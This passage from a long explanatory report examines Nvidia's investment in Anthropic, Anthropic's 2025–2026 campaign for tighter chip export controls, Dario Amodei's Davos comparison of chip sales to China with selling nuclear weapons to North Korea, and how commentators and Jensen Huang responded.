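Nvidia's total stake is harder to calculate because neither company disclosed the size of its February payment. If Nvidia paid the full $10 billion then, at a $380 billion valuation, it received about 2.6% of Anthropic, which with the 0.91% makes about 3.5%. That total is slightly too high because Anthropic has issued more shares since February. If Nvidia paid only a small sum in February, its total stake is not much above 1%. Siegler (2026), in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*, estimated 2.5% to 3.5%, which implies that Nvidia had paid most of the $10 billion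 before the offering.

Cape Fear Advisors instead linked the November 2026 purchase to the agreement of a year before, though it said this was its own inference. In that case, the $10 billion Nvidia spent at the offering would be the money it had promised in 2025. This can be only partly true, because Nvidia had promised at most $10 billion and had already paid some of it in February. At least some of the November purchase must therefore have been beyond that promise.

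The prospectus also links AMD's and Google's purchases to earlier contracts, and Cape Fear Advisors quoted no similar wording about Nvidia. The September talks also suggest that Nvidia was making a new decision. Nvidia probably invested well over $10 billion in Anthropic in total, but the exact amount is not public.

Nvidia's accounts do not show how much, if anything, it has invested in Anthropic. In its report for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia disclosed the planned investment and said the deal still had conditions to meet before it closed. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia then stopped naming Anthropic in its filings. In the three months to 26 April 2026, a period that includes the February round, Nvidia added a net $17.9 billion to its holdings in private companies, and it had promised another $27 billion. Three months later it still had $25 billion of such commitments, some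 of them to unnamed "AI model makers". These totals are large enough to include Anthropic, but Nvidia does not break them down.

### What influence the shares give Nvidia

A stake of 1% to 3.5% would give Nvidia little power in an ordinary company, and Anthropic's share structure gives it less. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N stock, which carries no votes except where the law requires them and belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". Cape Fear Advisors reported that the suppliers that invested in Anthropic before the offering held Class N stock.

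Voting shares would not give Nvidia much influence over Anthropic either. Anthropic's seven founders, including Amodei, jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses the majority of the board. Neither company has announced a board seat for Nvidia.

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo lists none with Nvidia. Some of the agreements give these suppliers leverage over Anthropic. Google, for example, can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue.

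No known term of Nvidia's investment limits what Amodei may say in public. The 2025 agreement is not public, so it could contain such a clause. If it does, the clause did not prevent his remarks at Davos, and Nvidia bought more shares ten months later.

Nvidia's influence is more likely to come from supplying chips. It decides who gets new chips when supply is short, and an AI company that receives them late can fall behind its competitors. Nvidia's money mattered more to Anthropic in 2025 than later. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and could have done without Nvidia's $10 billion far more easily than without its chips.

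## Anthropic's campaign for tighter chip controls in 2025

Amodei had been arguing for tighter chip controls for more than a year when he spoke in Davos. On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* in *The Wall Street Journal*. They asked the incoming administration to keep the export controls and close the gaps in them.

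They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and described it as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, an image Amodei repeated at Davos. They thought the country that built such AI first could pull ahead economically and militarily, and that its lead might last because advances in AI would build on one another. Training such models took high-end chips, which China could not make well or in large numbers.

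As evidence that the controls worked, they cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had said the embargo on high-end chips was his main obstacle. They did not name him, but Anthropic later attributed the same admission to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. This supports the view that Amodei's remark about "CEOs" at Davos referred to the heads of Chinese AI companies, although he spoke of several chief executives and Anthropic's 2025 documents quote only one.

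In their article, Amodei and Pottinger were more concerned about Chinese shell companies setting up data centres in countries still free to buy American chips than about direct sales to China, since the controls already covered the best chips. They wanted those countries to get the chips only if their data centres met security standards that the United States could verify and they promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exported hardware.

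Sceptics said that countries facing these terms would buy Chinese chips instead. The article argued that Huawei's best chips were much weaker than Nvidia's, and that no notable cluster of them existed outside China, which suggested that Huawei could not even meet demand at home.

### The DeepSeek essay

Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and had apparently cost far less to train. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay on his website, that the export controls had not failed, even though a Chinese company had built such a model under them.

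Amodei began with a guess that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by a factor of about four every year. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, appeared about a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it roughly as good as they would have been with half the computing power. Multiplying four by two, he concluded that V3 could have cost an eighth as much as those models and still fit the usual trend.

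Cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips either. If a model that can solve 40% of some set of programming tasks costs $10 million to train, and a new technique cuts that to $5 million, in Amodei's experience the developer still spends $10 million or more and gets a better model. He therefore expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

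American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might move ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not have them, only the United States and its allies would have such models, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. Amodei said the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits.

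In the essay, Amodei also estimated how much could be smuggled. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei accepted that $1 billion of trade could be hidden, but thought $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder. On that reasoning, legal sales matter more than smuggling, because only legal sales could easily bring China millions of chips.

Some of DeepSeek's chips were H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China a year before Davos. Amodei already thought "they should be banned", though they were much weaker than the H200.

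In defending the controls, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than American AI companies. This explained how the company could build a good model, but it also implied that the controls had not yet constrained it very much. He expected them to matter more with the next generation of data centres.

### The April filing

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. Semafor reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company's support for stronger chip controls put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia.

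Anthropic made its most detailed requests on 29 April in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a formal response to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 faced few restrictions, most of the world was in Tier 2, with limits on how many advanced chips each country could buy, and adversaries such as China in Tier 3 faced strict restrictions.

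Anthropic supported the rule and wanted three changes:

- **Tiers.** Tier 2 countries with good security should be able to buy more chips if they signed agreements with Washington. Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign one before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
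- **Small orders.** A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence, and the order did not count towards the country's limit. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold but did not propose a number.
- **Enforcement.** The Bureau of Industry and Security should get more money and staff to enforce the controls.

The small-order exemption was a weakness. Ten shell companies that each ordered just under the limit could together buy almost 17,000 H100s, a third of the total that DeepSeek reportedly owned, without the US government reviewing a licence application. The proposal on tiers would have loosened the rule for some countries.

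Anthropic also asked the government to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. It gave the example of the H20 chip. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth before the Trump administration blocked its export that April, a decision Anthropic applauded.

Anthropic cited figures from the research group Epoch AI as evidence that the controls were working. Since late 2021, American developers had increased the computing power used to train their models about fivefold a year, and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates, it would grow 125-fold in three years for American developers and 27-fold for Chinese ones. But the slowdown in China began before the first chip controls were imposed in October 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of it.

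In January, Amodei had written that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than its American competitors. Anthropic's filing instead quoted Liang as saying that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for less efficient use of data. Both claims could be true if the shortage was only beginning to affect DeepSeek, but Amodei and Anthropic each stressed the part that suited their argument.

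### Baby bumps and lobsters

Anthropic published a summary of the filing the next day. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) described Chinese smuggling operations involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, including smugglers who had hidden processors "in prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters".

In response, an Nvidia spokesperson said American companies should focus on innovation rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, *Fortune*). Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to use regulators to win in AI, and said China had half the world's AI researchers. Anthropic stood by its filing and replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

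The filing's footnotes, which the summary left out, cite a source for each story. One is a December 2022 Wccftech report about a woman who faked a pregnancy to get more than 200 Intel processors past customs, and the other is a November 2023 *PC Magazine* report about drivers from Hong Kong who carried Nvidia GPUs with a load of lobsters. If Nvidia meant that Anthropic had made the stories up, it was wrong.

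But the first story involved Intel's Alder Lake processors, which go into ordinary personal computers, so it is not evidence about the trade in AI chips. The lobster case did involve Nvidia products, but Nvidia also sells GPUs for gaming, and Anthropic did not say which kind the drivers had carried. Nvidia was right that a false belly is an implausible way to move data-centre hardware.

Another of the filing's examples was a "major smuggling operation" that Anthropic said had sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company. Anthropic valued the chips at $12 million, which is about $226 each. By its own figures an H100 cost around $23,500, so these were clearly not AI chips of that class. This makes the example weak, though neither company mentioned the problem.

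The filing's best evidence was a fraud case in Singapore over $390 million of servers, which Anthropic said had been intended for DeepSeek, and a report in *The Information* of smuggling deals worth more than $100 million each. The Singapore case was still only an allegation, but it involved hardware an AI developer could use, in quantities that could matter. Because the filing also mentioned the baby bumps, Nvidia could answer the smuggling argument without discussing Singapore.

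Nvidia had its own interest in the outcome, since tighter rules would reduce its sales abroad. Huang had told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the industry was already being pushed out of China. He warned that the Diffusion Rule would force it to "retreat from the rest of the world" and leave those markets to Huawei.

The Trump administration gave Nvidia most of what it wanted. It dropped the Diffusion Rule in May, and in July it reversed the H20 decision that Anthropic had applauded. Anthropic welcomed much of the administration's AI Action Plan that month, but in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* it still called strict export controls a crucial next step.

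### "Almost everything"

The dispute became personal in June at the VivaTech trade show in Paris. Asked about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei said (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*).

Huang then said Amodei believed that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Huang thought developers should work in the open and not do it "in a dark room and tell me it's safe". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard for every developer, including Anthropic.

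Amodei responded on the *Big Technology* podcast on 30 July. He said it was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that he was also angry at being called a "doomer". His father died in 2006 of an illness that became far more curable a few years later, and Amodei said this taught him how urgent the benefits of AI were.

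Nvidia then accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain, and open-source software is released for others to use and change. Amodei had called open source a "red herring" in AI because people who can download a language model still cannot read how it works.

Huang's charge does not fit what Amodei had written about chips. The DeepSeek essay assumed that several American companies would build very powerful AI and would all have the chips to do it. Amodei did say openly that he wanted to limit which countries could build it. Anthropic could benefit from that, since its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips, but so could OpenAI, Google and every other American developer.

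Anthropic also gave up some business. In September it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese groups from using Claude, wherever in the world they operated.

### The GAIN AI Act

That autumn the argument moved to Congress. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, was a bill by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. It would have required companies seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern" to certify that they had served American customers first. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) describes this requirement and argues against it.

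The early version of the bill looked broader. In September, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported that the Senate text put American buyers ahead of all foreign buyers, including those in allied countries, and would have denied exports of the most powerful chips. By December, reports described a bill aimed at China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

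During a chip shortage, a rule that gives American customers priority can have much the same effect as a ban on sales to China. If American customers are waiting for every chip that Nvidia can make, none are left for China. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defended the bill in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*, arguing that while chips were scarce, each one sold abroad was one that Americans could not use.

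Microsoft publicly supported the bill. Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that it did too, and Anthropic was also in favour, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) had already reported that Anthropic lobbied on the bill, among other subjects, that summer.

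All three companies stood to gain because they needed more chips than they could get. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) added that they favoured a clause exempting "trusted entities" from export licences, which would have helped cloud companies equip their data centres abroad. Anthropic's security argument matched its commercial interest more closely on this bill than on anything else it supported that year. The report appeared in mid-November, days before Anthropic and Nvidia announced their investment agreement.

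Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill. Nvidia said it would interfere with the market and restrict competition for advanced chips worldwide. The Center for Strategic and International Studies objected in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* that the bill would restrict even chips that posed no threat to national security.

The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, as Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported in September. He and other officials later told Banks that the bill would have little effect because the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports.

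The Senate attached the bill to its annual defence policy legislation, which it passed in October by 77 votes to 20. That vote was on the whole defence package, so it is a poor measure of support for the chip provision. By 3 December lawmakers had left the provision out of the final text. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia, but White House opposition and the absence of a similar provision in the House version would have made the bill hard to pass anyway. Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December.

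Part of Banks's idea survived in the January 2026 rule, with its condition that sales to China must not delay American orders.

### What the companies spent

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up more than 330%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Nvidia spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Each company had spent about $700,000 in 2024. For comparison, Meta spent $26.3 million in 2025.

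Nvidia spent more than two-thirds of its lobbying total in the second half of the year, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act. It spent $1.9 million in the third quarter and $1.46 million in the fourth. Quiver Quantitative lists the GAIN AI Act among the subjects of Nvidia's fourth-quarter filing, along with the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop buyers from redirecting legally exported chips to China. It also lists energy, quantum computing and workforce development. Companies do not have to divide their spending by subject, so the disclosures do not show how much either company spent lobbying on chip controls.

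### The H200 testimony

Anthropic asked the government to block H200 sales to China seven weeks before Davos and six days before Trump approved them. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, testified to a Senate foreign relations subcommittee on 2 December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) praised the administration for keeping Blackwell chips from China and urged it to refuse chips "close in performance to the Blackwell, such as H200-class chips". This description overstated the H200's performance, since the B200, a Blackwell chip, is much faster.

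Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably produced a hundred times as many. He cited, among other sources, earlier congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who would defend the H200 rule in January.

He also rejected the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology. He argued that the Chinese government would buy them only until its own industry could replace them, and that the purchases would give that industry time to catch up. He compared this with 5G networks, where he said Chinese companies had used foreign help to fill gaps in their technology and then used subsidies to push competitors out.

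Anthropic continued its wider campaign. Chhabra asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which he considered a more lasting source of leverage than chips. He also asked for limits on Chinese companies' use of American cloud computing and AI models. He told the senators that relaxing the chip controls might come to look like "strategic folly on par with" the Clinton administration's decision to let China into the World Trade Organization.

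### What changed at Davos

Most of what Amodei told Micklethwait was a year old. He and Pottinger had already written about the "country of geniuses", the Chinese admission about the embargo and the long American lead in chipmaking. Chhabra had already made the specific request about the H200 and answered the argument about dependence that Amodei mocked with his Boeing analogy.

The argument that a lead over China would give companies time for safety was new. In the 2025 documents, the purpose of the lead was to win. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei looked forward to a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies. In his session with Hassabis, he wanted the lead partly so that American companies could slow down. These aims conflict to some extent, because a country that slows down loses some of its lead.

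Amodei's tone at Davos was also much harsher. Throughout 2025 Anthropic had been careful to flatter the administration, crediting the first Trump administration with seeing the importance of AI early and complaining that Biden had acted too slowly. Chhabra's comparison with the World Trade Organization was about a trade policy that many Americans came to regret over the years, and he made it conditional on continued progress in AI. Amodei's comparison was to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which would be an immediate danger and which any listener would already consider a mistake.

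Amodei had also become more dismissive of DeepSeek. In January 2025 he credited its engineers with "genuine and impressive innovations", but at Davos he said its models were tuned for tests. He had predicted that a shortage of chips would hold China back, which could explain the change, but the available estimates give no sign that China had fallen further behind. In his essay he put DeepSeek's V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and a year later Hassabis put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about six months. Both figures are rough, and they come from different people.

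## How commentators read the criticism

Many early commentators asked why Amodei would attack chip sales that Nvidia, an investor in Anthropic, wanted to make. The American Bazaar wrote that his comments "landed as a surprise" because of the ties between the two companies, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* called it "a bit unusual" to rebuke an investor. Commentators have offered four explanations. Anthropic may have been doing so well that Amodei did not need to worry about offending Nvidia. He may also have believed that the sales were dangerous, wanted to hold back Chinese competitors, or got carried away on stage.

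### Confidence

Connie Loizos of TechCrunch argued that Anthropic was strong enough for Amodei to speak without fearing for the business. Nvidia's later investments support this. Three weeks after Davos, Nvidia made part of the investment it had promised in 2025, and it bought $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Amodei could not have known in January that Nvidia would do this, but he did know that much of Anthropic's computing ran on chips from Google and Amazon.

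Confidence explains why Amodei felt able to make the remark, but not why he wanted to. Anthropic had already quarrelled publicly with Nvidia in spring 2025, when it was a smaller company, so it did not need its later strength to take this position. Loizos's explanation better accounts for the change in tone. It would be weaker if Anthropic had privately expected Nvidia to retaliate, for example by delaying chips, but no sign of that has become public.

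### Conviction

Joe Khawam (2026) took Amodei's stated reasons at face value in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare. The article cited the North Korea comparison as an example of AI laboratories endorsing restrictions on national security grounds. *Davos was the tell*, from the newsletter Neural Foundry, called Anthropic's stance "ideological positioning" and noted that the company had backed legislation against Nvidia's interests.

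The comparison was a good choice if Amodei wanted Washington's attention. Harvey (2026), in *Anthropic CEO*, saw "an air for the dramatic" in Amodei's interviews that week. Reuters quoted the comparison the next day in a report on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Khawam was still quoting it in March.

The best evidence that Amodei is acting from conviction is that his position did not change when Nvidia invested in Anthropic. In January 2025, long before the investment, he was already calling limits on China's access to chips "existentially important", as 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reported. (404 Media was sceptical of his goal, which it summed up as living under all-powerful American AI instead of all-powerful Chinese AI.) Two weeks after the company announced the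 Nvidia deal, Anthropic's Chhabra asked the Senate to block H200 sales to China.

Amodei also kept pressing the issue after Davos. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that his message to lawmakers included cutting off chip exports, passing a law on AI transparency and taxing ultra-wealthy AI executives. He is one of those executives, so at least part of what he proposed would cost him money.

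Amodei's consistency is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems, however, because Anthropic had Chinese competitors throughout and so always had a commercial interest in the same position. Cases where the belief and the interest conflicted are more useful. Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, and Amodei risked annoying Nvidia, a supplier, at Davos. Both cases suggest conviction, though the size of the sacrifice is unknown in each.

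### Commercial interest

Khawam also described the conflict of interest. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, while AI developers compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from the chips. A Chinese developer with fewer chips can train fewer models and serve fewer customers, and some of the customers it cannot serve may go to Anthropic.

Critics had suspected this motive since Amodei's essay on DeepSeek in January 2025. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* argued that DeepSeek had caused an "existential crisis" for Anthropic. It also found "a hint of hypocrisy" in Amodei because he wanted to keep American chips from China a few months after writing about AI curing disease and ending poverty.

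The most detailed accusation of commercial self-interest came from a Chinese state newspaper in June 2026, in response to a policy paper that Anthropic had published in May. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accused the company of belittling Chinese developers to make itself look better, using political power against them, and seeking Washington's help to sell more abroad. Its main evidence was a price comparison by Morph, an American benchmarking company, in which producing 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable ones from OpenAI, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Fudan University, in Shanghai, was milder about a later essay by Amodei, saying that his proposals "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests".

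The newspaper has an obvious interest of its own, but a price gap of that size would worry any company. Amodei claimed at Davos that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model, which TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) listed among his main points. This suggests that the threat was still small. If so, Anthropic had little to gain immediately from holding Chinese companies back. But the claim leaves out customers who chose a cheap Chinese model without approaching Anthropic, and a company can fear a competitor before it starts losing contracts.

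By July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the best American models. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its own closed models. Amodei replied that he had "never advocated" a ban.

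A ban on open-weight models would help Anthropic more directly than chip controls do, because it would remove cheap alternatives that already exist. If Amodei had asked for such a ban, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. Anthropic's absence from the letter leaves some room to suspect a commercial motive.

Self-interest is also a weak explanation for the North Korea comparison. OpenAI and Google would gain from chip controls too, but only Anthropic risked offending Nvidia with that remark. An endorsement of the AI OVERWATCH Act, like Microsoft's, would have served the same commercial purpose with less risk.

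### A slip of the tongue

Loizos also considered the possibility that Amodei had simply got carried away, but thought it less likely. PC Gamer's quotation gives that possibility some support because it includes the "I don't know" just before the comparison, which sounds like someone searching for an example.

Amodei used the comparison twice that day. AP's *Anthropic CEO warns against Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he told the audience at his session with Hassabis that the analogy "should just make clear" how he saw the matter. He may have improvised the wording the first time, but he plainly stood by it, and there is no public record of him correcting it or apologizing to Nvidia.

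### The White House and its allies

The White House did not publicly answer Amodei at first. Neither it nor a spokesperson for Sacks responded to Reuters' request for comment for a 21 January report. Nvidia did not respond either, and Anthropic declined to comment on the bill.

Sacks appeared on stage in Davos that same day with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, reported that Sacks feared a "fit of pessimism" would make America lose its lead in AI. Sacks cited a proposed halt to data-centre construction and the prospect of 1,200 different state laws. Bove reported nothing from him about chips or Amodei, though Amodei would be an obvious target for a complaint about pessimism.

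Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, a charge Amodei rejected (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In January 2026, five days before Amodei's remark, Sacks endorsed a more partisan accusation by reposting a message from an account called Wall Street Mav with the word "Correct". The post claimed that Obama and Biden staffers and "Never Trumpers", Republicans opposed to Trump, were behind the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to Reuters, it also claimed that Amodei had hired former Biden staffers to push the issue.

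About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill around the same time, and one of them, Laura Loomer, counted Amodei among "Democrat AI executives". Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found that the posts shared phrases and even a typo. It suspected a paid campaign but could not show that anyone had paid. It also acknowledged that Sacks may have been agreeing only with the post's argument about presidential authority.

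Republicans were part of the campaign against chip sales, so party loyalty is a poor explanation for it. Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, introduced the bill, and every cosponsor at the time was a Republican. Matt Pottinger, who co-wrote with Amodei on chip controls, had worked for Trump.

Nvidia made a different complaint during the 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act, when it blamed the proposed limits on "A.I. doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Amodei's opponents have accused him both of being a doomer and of seeking regulatory capture, but the two charges are hard to reconcile. A doomer believes in the danger and exaggerates it, while a company seeking regulatory capture uses the danger as an excuse.

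### Chinese commentators

Chinese public comment in January was more about whether to buy the chips than about Amodei. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that month that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", and that China would still develop its own chips. Wei was defending imports to an audience that wanted self-reliance, not answering Amodei, but the purpose he gave is close to the effect Amodei feared the chips would have.

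Anthropic became a popular subject in China that spring, when the Pentagon moved to blacklist the company in a dispute over its limits on military uses of Claude. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed the commentary and found a good deal of glee. One outlet said Anthropic had long been "peddling the 'China AI threat narrative' to Washington". Several commentators argued that American AI companies had strengthened the government's claim to control their technology by presenting it as vital to national security. The Atlantic Council gave Amodei's North Korea comparison as an example of that rhetoric.

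These commentators had a point, because a government that accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons is unlikely to let a private company decide how its models may be used. The comparison also weakens the purely commercial explanation of Amodei's remark, since it invited government control of his own product, although he may not have foreseen this.

### Belief, interest and the policy

A founder can easily hold a sincere belief that also serves their commercial interests. Amodei expects AI to become powerful enough to decide which country is strongest. Anyone who expects that has reason to start an AI company and to worry about Chinese ones. Once the company exists, its founder also gains financially when Chinese developers fall behind.

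The interest can also shape the belief without dishonesty, because people tend to look less hard for flaws in an argument that suits them. When Amodei judged Chinese models at Davos, for instance, he set aside the public tests they did well on and relied on Anthropic's own sales.

Amodei's motives matter most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how many contracts Anthropic has lost, or that rest heavily on his judgement, such as how soon AI will surpass people. They matter much less for the H200's effect on Chinese AI, which other people can study. If the chips would do little for China, blocking them could be a mistake even if Amodei is sincere. Equally, the sales are no safer because Anthropic would gain from a ban. Nvidia's arguments for the sales could likewise be right even though, by one estimate during the 2025 fight, it could have sold as much as $50 billion of AI chips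 to China in a year.

Several specialists who don't sell AI models reached conclusions close to Amodei's, as Khawam reported, though they were judging the January rule and not his choice of words. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the government would find it very hard to verify the buyers' promises. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted a ban on all AI chip exports to China, and argued that no permissive policy could both be enforced and protect national security. Pottinger told Congress that the lack of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" for Chinese AI, but he has written with Amodei on the subject, so his agreement is not independent support.

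Other observers doubted the policy without questioning Amodei's motives. Brussels Report quoted his remarks and called past experience with such restrictions "not exactly reassuring". William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, criticised both sides in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He argued that supporters of strict controls underrate the harm to American companies, which lose revenue they need for their next products while foreign buyers turn to other suppliers. He thought supporters of looser controls ignore how much of the technology will reach China and Russia through careless sales or smuggling.

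Reinsch wrote the column after the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. He thought neither strict nor loose controls were clearly better, and concluded that the United States would do best to "run faster".

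## How Nvidia responded

Nvidia appears to have issued no public statement in January 2026 about Amodei's remarks, and it did not respond to Reuters the week Amodei made them. The first known response to the North Korea comparison from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, came on a podcast in April. He attacked the same idea at Stanford University in May.

Nvidia's silence was unusual, since in 2025 a spokesperson had publicly accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Nvidia has not given a reason, but it may have seen less to gain from a quarrel in January 2026. The government had just opened the way to H200 sales, Amodei had aimed most of his criticism at the government, and Nvidia was about to invest in Anthropic's February funding round.

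### Huang at Davos

Huang appeared on the main stage in Davos on Wednesday 21 January, the day after Amodei's interview, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026) reported. Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock and interim co-chair of the forum, interviewed him.

Fink asked how AI could help developing countries. He said he had read something from Anthropic that weekend that found educated people were using AI the most. Huang replied that every country should build its own AI, and that AI was the easiest software in history to use. "Claude is incredible," he added, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said Anthropic had made a "huge leap" in developing it, that "we use it all over our company", and that anyone with a software company should use it.

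He then praised ChatGPT as "probably the most successful consumer AI in history". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Anthropic's Claude 'Incredible'* (Haider, 2026) quoted his praise of Claude without that sentence, which made it sound more like a special endorsement than it was. Huang had also praised Anthropic's programming tool in November, when Nvidia announced its investment in the company. His comments at Davos are therefore weak evidence of how he took Amodei's remarks, or whether he had heard them. Nvidia's own account of the session, *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*, leaves out Claude, Amodei and China.

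Huang disagreed with Amodei that morning, without naming him. He called DeepSeek's release of an open reasoning model "a huge event" for most industries, and said AI was "not so incredibly hard to train these days". A day earlier, Amodei had said that DeepSeek tuned its models for tests and that a lack of chips was holding China back.

### "Lunacy"

Huang's April reply came in *Jensen Huang* (2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on April 15. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said he did not know whether selling chips to China was a good idea and liked to argue against his guests. He had asked Amodei on the show why America and China could not both have a "country of geniuses". With Huang he took the opposite side, and they argued about China for more than 37 minutes.

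Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a few days before. Anthropic was keeping the model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. It had reportedly found thousands of serious ones, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for 27 years. Patel asked whether China would threaten American security if it had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Huang said China already had enough computing power to do that, and later asked why American policy should give up so much of the world market.

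Patel answered by paraphrasing Amodei's Davos remark from memory, saying the chip sales were like Boeing bragging about the sale of nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing had made the missile casings. Huang replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy."

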